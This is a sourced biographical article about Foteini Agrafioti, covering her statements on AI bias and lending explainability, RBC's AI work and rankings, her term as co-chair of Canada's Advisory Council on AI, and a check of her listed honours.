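In May 2019 Agrafioti discussed bias with an RBC colleague, Stackhouse, in *AI for Good*. Her main example was Google's translation software. Older systems matched words between languages, whereas newer ones learned from large collections of documents in both languages, which improved translation dramatically. But the documents mentioned more male than female doctors and more female than male nurses. Given an English sentence about a female doctor and a male nurse, the software could swap the genders in French. She said nobody at Google had intended this and that the bias was already in the data.

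She saw a similar problem in face recognition, part of her original field, biometrics. Deep learning could now recognise people who had grown a beard or changed their hair, but it worked poorly for ethnic groups with few faces in the training data. San Francisco had just banned its city agencies from using the technology, and she called the ban "an excellent, bold move".

Agrafioti doubted that anyone could remove bias completely and added that "some biases are good", such as a driver's tendency to slow down on wet roads. That tendency is a sensible response to risk, so it is a bias in a different sense from the translation error, which misrepresents people because of their gender. Her examples of good bias therefore give no reason to tolerate unfair bias.

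In the Rotman interview she applied the argument to lending. A model trained on a bank's past loan decisions may repeat any unfairness in them. She said a bank had to make sure "beyond a doubt" that there was no bias before using AI in such areas, so its models had to be explainable. She considered virtually all the great machine-learning models of the time unexplainable, and said a bank could not grant or refuse credit "without understanding exactly why the algorithm made the decision".

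This strict standard was hard to reconcile with her view a year earlier that bias was very hard to remove. Explaining a decision also does not make it fair. A rule that refuses loans in certain postal codes is easy to explain, yet it may exclude an ethnic group that lives there. A bank needs to test separately how its decisions affect different groups.

Her known statements from 2025 are more general. In RBC's *Preparing our workforce for a future with AI*, she said the bank was "mindful of the risks" and had invested heavily in responsible development, and she listed fairness and transparency among its standards. She neither repeated nor withdrew her 2020 condition for lending. She has no known 2026 statement on either subject.

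RBC's practice has changed, since ATOM now contributes to credit decisions. Mori still listed explainability among the challenges for machine learning in finance when introducing a talk on ATOM. In its published principles, RBC commits to testing for fairness and to seeking to provide information that helps people understand "the factors that led to a decision", which is a lower standard than understanding exactly why the decision was made. Whether RBC meets Agrafioti's standard depends on how it uses ATOM's output. If ATOM supplies one measurement to a simpler model, the bank can show how much that measurement counted, but it may still be unable to explain how ATOM produced it.

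In its most concrete lending result, RBC reported in October 2026 that machine learning had let it offer Canadians with less than two years of credit history about 40% more credit limit increases than its older methods would have, worth close to $300 million in extra credit. RBC did not name the model. The result suggests that richer data can help people poorly served by traditional credit scores, but without repayment rates it is impossible to tell whether the extra lending was sound.

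### The Evident ranking and the AI Group

RBC ranked third in the 2025 Evident AI Index, in which the London firm Evident compares 50 banks on AI talent, innovation, leadership and transparency. *TD cracks global top 10 for AI again* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that RBC kept third place in October 2026, behind JPMorgan and Capital One. An Evident director said early investment had helped North American banks and cited RBC's founding of Borealis as an example, which is outside support for the institute's importance. The ranking does not directly test whether products such as ATOM work.

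Sources disagree on how long RBC has held third place. The bank said in its 2026 announcement that this was its fifth straight year there, but Chouiekh counts three. A year earlier, RBC (2025) had claimed four consecutive years "among the top three", so it may have ranked first or second in some of them.

RBC's counts of its AI patent filings are also hard to reconcile. In the 2025 announcement, RBC reported over 1,000 patent filings, 20% of them on AI, or roughly 200. When it announced its new AI Group, it reported more than 1,200 filings since 2019, 635 of them related to AI. Even if all of the 200 or so additional filings concerned AI, the total would be only about 400, so RBC probably used different definitions of an AI patent.

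Bruce Ross, previously RBC's head of technology and operations, took charge of the AI Group in February 2026 and reports to the chief executive, Dave McKay. *RBC’s new AI chief says data will set winners apart* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that the group absorbed Borealis. Ross's responsibilities include data platforms, AI research and governance (RBC, *Bruce Ross*, 2026), so they overlap with Agrafioti's. His group is meant to help RBC gain $700 million to $1 billion in value from AI by 2027. *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Ross declined to disclose how much the bank had made so far and said it had no immediate plans to sell its AI technology.

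RBC's website still listed Agrafioti as senior vice-president, data and AI, and chief science officer in August 2026. Her biography doesn't say whom she reports to, and neither the announcement of the AI Group nor Ross's profile mentions her. RBC quoted McKay and Agrafioti in its announcement of the 2025 Evident ranking, and McKay, Ross and Naim Kazmi, the new head of technology and operations, in 2026. This does not establish that Agrafioti's job changed, and no known public record since August confirms her current position or shows whether she reports to Ross.

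## Advisory posts and public honours

Agrafioti co-chaired the Advisory Council on AI, which the federal government created in May 2019. RBC's biography still lists this as a current post, but the government had named two other co-chairs by March 2025. Some of her honours also need checking, since the University of Toronto's list of winners for one of them does not include her.

### The Advisory Council on AI

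Navdeep Bains, then the innovation minister, announced the council while in Paris for a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Agrafioti's co-chair was Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), who had won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. According to the Government of Canada (2019), the council would advise on building up Canada's strengths in AI, finding opportunities for economic growth and making sure AI reflected Canadian values. It would also support Canada's work on AI in the G7, the G20, the OECD and the World Economic Forum.

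The council began with 15 members. *Agrafioti and Bengio to chair new Advisory Council on AI* (Lawes, 2019) listed the 13 besides the co-chairs. Four ran companies and four specialised in the ethics or law of technology. The other five were Canada's chief science adviser, an executive of the National Research Council, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, and Elissa Strome, who directed the national AI strategy at the research organisation CIFAR. Agrafioti already knew Sutton, who advised RBC's Edmonton laboratory.

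In *Element AI’s Yoshua Bengio and RBC’s Foteini Agrafioti to co-chair government panel*, Schwartz (2019) expected the council to be more commercial than the research partnership on AI ethics that Canada had formed with France and the UK. He also pointed out that Google had two seats, held by Hinton, a Google vice-president, and Sutton, who worked for its sister company DeepMind. The council's first working group confirmed his expectation.

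### Two working groups

The Commercialization Working Group started in August 2019. Its task was to work out how Canadian-owned AI could produce economic growth, including higher productivity, benefits for consumers and new jobs. In ISED's *Commercialization Working Group Final Report February 2020* (2020) (ISED is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that runs the council), the group argued that Canada had only a brief window to profit from its lead in research and talent. Its recommendations came under five headings:

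- People: a larger supply of workers with AI skills.
- Policy: laws and regulations that make it easier to bring AI to market.
- Program: incentives for companies to adopt AI.
- Podium: publicity for Canadian successes.
- Platform: access to computing power and infrastructure.

The argument fitted Agrafioti's own worry about losing researchers to the United States. In a 2017 interview with e-ptolemeos.gr, a Greek news site, she also said that American companies had been quicker to exploit research funded by the Canadian state. The similarity is not evidence that she drafted any of the report.

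ISED's *Annual report 2020–21* calls the council's advice and the group's work "critical in realizing this next phase of AI investment in Canada". The report is weak evidence for that, because it covers the council's own work and governments have many reasons to fund a growing industry. The minister did at least receive the recommendations in early 2020.

The Public Awareness Working Group followed in 2020, and Strome was one of its co-chairs by November 2021. It planned a national survey, a series of online public discussions and a report combining the two. In spring 2021, it held virtual workshops across the country with CIFAR and the University of Montreal's Algora Lab. Its report, ISED's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recommended campaigns to teach people about AI, continued public dialogue, and a network of practitioners that would try to reach underrepresented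 communities.

The council extended the group's mandate to include consulting Indigenous communities. The group hired a firm called Resurgence to run the consultations, and the council approved the firm's report in November 2023.

### What the council discussed

ISED's *Meeting summaries* cover ten meetings between November 2021 and November 2023, all held by video. They report what "members" said without naming them, and senior civil servants chaired all five meetings in 2023, so none of the opinions below can be attributed to Agrafioti. The closest thing to a record of her own views is from February 2022, when the co-chairs, also unnamed, said the council should have "an early and active role in informing AI policy".

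In September 2022 officials asked for comments on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the federal rules for departments that use software in decisions about the public. Members said that it may be unacceptable to use an algorithm nobody can understand, but that a model that is easier to explain may be less accurate. Officials replied that a human already had to make the final decision in high-impact cases. Some members doubted that this was practical, since it could cancel out the time saved by automation, and questioned whether it reduced the risks. Both sides agreed that the human reviewers would need training.

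The largest subject was the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, a wider bill on privacy and data. AIDA would have put legal duties on companies that built or operated "high-impact" AI systems, and left much of the detail to later regulations. At the February 2023 meeting, members worried that it focused too much on how companies developed a system and too little on misuse afterwards. Officials explained that a developer would assess a system for its intended use and document the safeguards, and that if somebody then misused it in operation, whoever was managing it would be liable.

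Members also asked why the privacy part of the bill required companies to explain algorithmic decisions while AIDA did not. Officials said they would consider the point further in committee. Consultations on the first regulations would take an estimated two years after the bill became law, and some members feared that the wait would discourage investment.

By April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the discussion had become more urgent. Members called for faster regulation and suggested watermarking AI output so that people can recognise it. They passed on complaints from start-ups that AIDA would burden even small experiments. Someone objected that a recent open letter on AI treated the technology as inherently bad. This was evidently the letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments", which Bengio had signed, so the council did not all agree.

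The government drew up a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) as a stopgap while AIDA was still in Parliament. The council reviewed the code in September 2023. Members wanted security measures even for systems that were not open to the public, and they preferred to base rules on a system's potential harm rather than on whether it was generative. They objected to treating fairness purely as a problem of data, since a model's design can also cause unfairness. They also asked what incentive companies would have to comply.

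That last question became more important when AIDA lapsed with the end of the parliamentary session in January 2025. The code had been meant to fill the gap until AIDA took effect. It had 46 signatories by March 2025.

### When her term ended

At the November 2023 meeting, Simon Kennedy, ISED's deputy minister, thanked members for their contributions "throughout the term", which suggests the term was ending. ISED lists no further meeting until June 2025, when the members introduced themselves.

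Between those meetings, the government replaced the council's leadership. *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), a Government of Canada news release dated 6 March, names Diane Gutiw of the consulting company CGI and Olivier Blais of the AI company Moov AI as co-chairs of the "refreshed" council. Agrafioti had therefore stopped being co-chair by then, possibly more than a year earlier, but no known public record gives the exact date.

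ISED's *Member biographies* listed 11 people in June 2026, and she was not among them, even as an ordinary member. Only Bengio and Strome remained of the original 15.

In August 2026, RBC Borealis still wrote that Agrafioti "serves as Co-Chair" of the council. The government appoints the council and is the better authority on who belongs to it, so RBC's statement was at least about 17 months out of date, probably because nobody had updated the page. Agrafioti is a former co-chair.

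### Who has advised Ottawa since

The government has since added other advisory bodies, and Agrafioti is not on the membership lists of the two main ones. In September 2025 it set up the AI Strategy Task Force to help write a new national strategy. RBC had a seat, but ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce* shows that it went to Alex LaPlante, a vice-president in the bank's cash management technology business, who worked on education and skills. The task force finished its work after the government launched the strategy, AI for All, in June 2026.

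On 2 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists Bengio among the members, along with Ajay Agrawal, founder of the Creative Destruction Lab, the start-up programme Bionym took part in. According to ISED, the older Advisory Council continues, and the new council is meant to build on it.

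### Editorial boards and a TEDMED talk

Several biographies credit Agrafioti with serving on the editorial review boards of "several scientific journals". Canada's Top 40 Under 40, the Creative Destruction Lab and the technology festival CogX use nearly identical wording, so they probably copied the same text, supplied by her or RBC. Such boards usually consist of researchers who agree to review submitted papers regularly. Membership would be unremarkable for somebody with her publication record, but the claim can't be checked because none of these biographies names a journal.

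The same biographies call her a "TED speaker". This probably refers to *Beating passcodes*, a talk she gave while at Architech for TEDMED, a health and medicine conference licensed by TED. The Creative Destruction Lab lists her as an alumna, which refers to her time there as a founder, not to any mentoring of other companies.

### Inventor of the Year

TEDMED's biography also says that the University of Toronto named Agrafioti "Inventor of the Year" in 2012 for HeartID. The other three biographies repeat the title and year. The university's records do not support the claim as stated.

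U of T Engineering, the university's engineering faculty, published the list of winners after the ceremony on 7 June 2012. The faculty reported that the competition honoured 15 inventors, and it listed 15 names, including co-inventors. The list includes Agrafioti's supervisor, Dimitrios Hatzinakos, but not Agrafioti. The faculty's annual report, *Performance Indicators 2012*, also lists Hatzinakos as a winner.

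Agrafioti's connection to Hatzinakos's award is probably HeartID. The university does not say in its list which invention won, but HeartID came out of her doctorate under him, and Bionym was commercialising it at the time. Professors directed all the winning projects, and the university's vice-president for research stressed how much students contributed. Agrafioti may well have shared in the winning work, and the university may have recognised her in a certificate or a longer description of the project.

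However, the list names co-inventors for other projects. Eyal de Lara and Michael Brudno, for instance, appear with three co-inventors, while Hatzinakos appears alone. If the university had counted Agrafioti as a joint winner, it should have listed her beside him. The present evidence suggests only that Hatzinakos, her supervisor, won the award in 2012, probably for research in which she had a large part.

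The title is also less exclusive than it sounds, because the university gave ten awards in 2012, across three fields. U of T Electrical and Computer Engineering's *Inventors of the Year 2013* (2013) describes the following year's competition. Faculty members and trainees could enter if they had reported their invention to the university's commercialisation office within the past five years, and judges considered its uniqueness, potential global impact and commercial appeal. If the 2012 rules were similar, doctoral students were eligible, and the award reflected an invention's promise more than its market success.

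### Top 40 Under 40 and the AI 150

Agrafioti received a Canada's Top 40 Under 40 award, which recognises young achievers in Canadian business, and appears in the organisers' full list, *2017*. She told e-ptolemeos.gr that Next Canada, which helps young people start companies, had nominated her about a year earlier, and that she felt awe when she saw the other names. The ceremony took place in Toronto on 2 November 2017.

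The organisers' page on her describes her work at RBC, Architech and Nymi but doesn't specify which of these persuaded the judges. When she received the award, she had been at RBC for little more than a year, and the bank had not yet launched Aiden or NOMI Forecast, so the award must have been mainly for her earlier career and the beginnings of the research institute.

Agrafioti's most recent honour is a place in *Artificial Intelligence 150 2025*, a list of executives for 2025–2026 compiled by the American technology research and advisory firm Constellation Research. It gives her title as head of RBC Borealis and chief science officer. The list is alphabetical and unranked. It also includes chief data officers at banks and retailers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the White House adviser David Sacks.

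Constellation accepts nominations through a form on its website. It praises everyone on the list in the same general terms, for understanding how AI is changing the world, and gives no reasons or scores for individual choices. It also has a commercial interest in the selection, because it invites those it selects to join its executive network. The listing is a sign of Agrafioti's standing in the industry, but it carries less weight than an award for which judges compared specific pieces of work.
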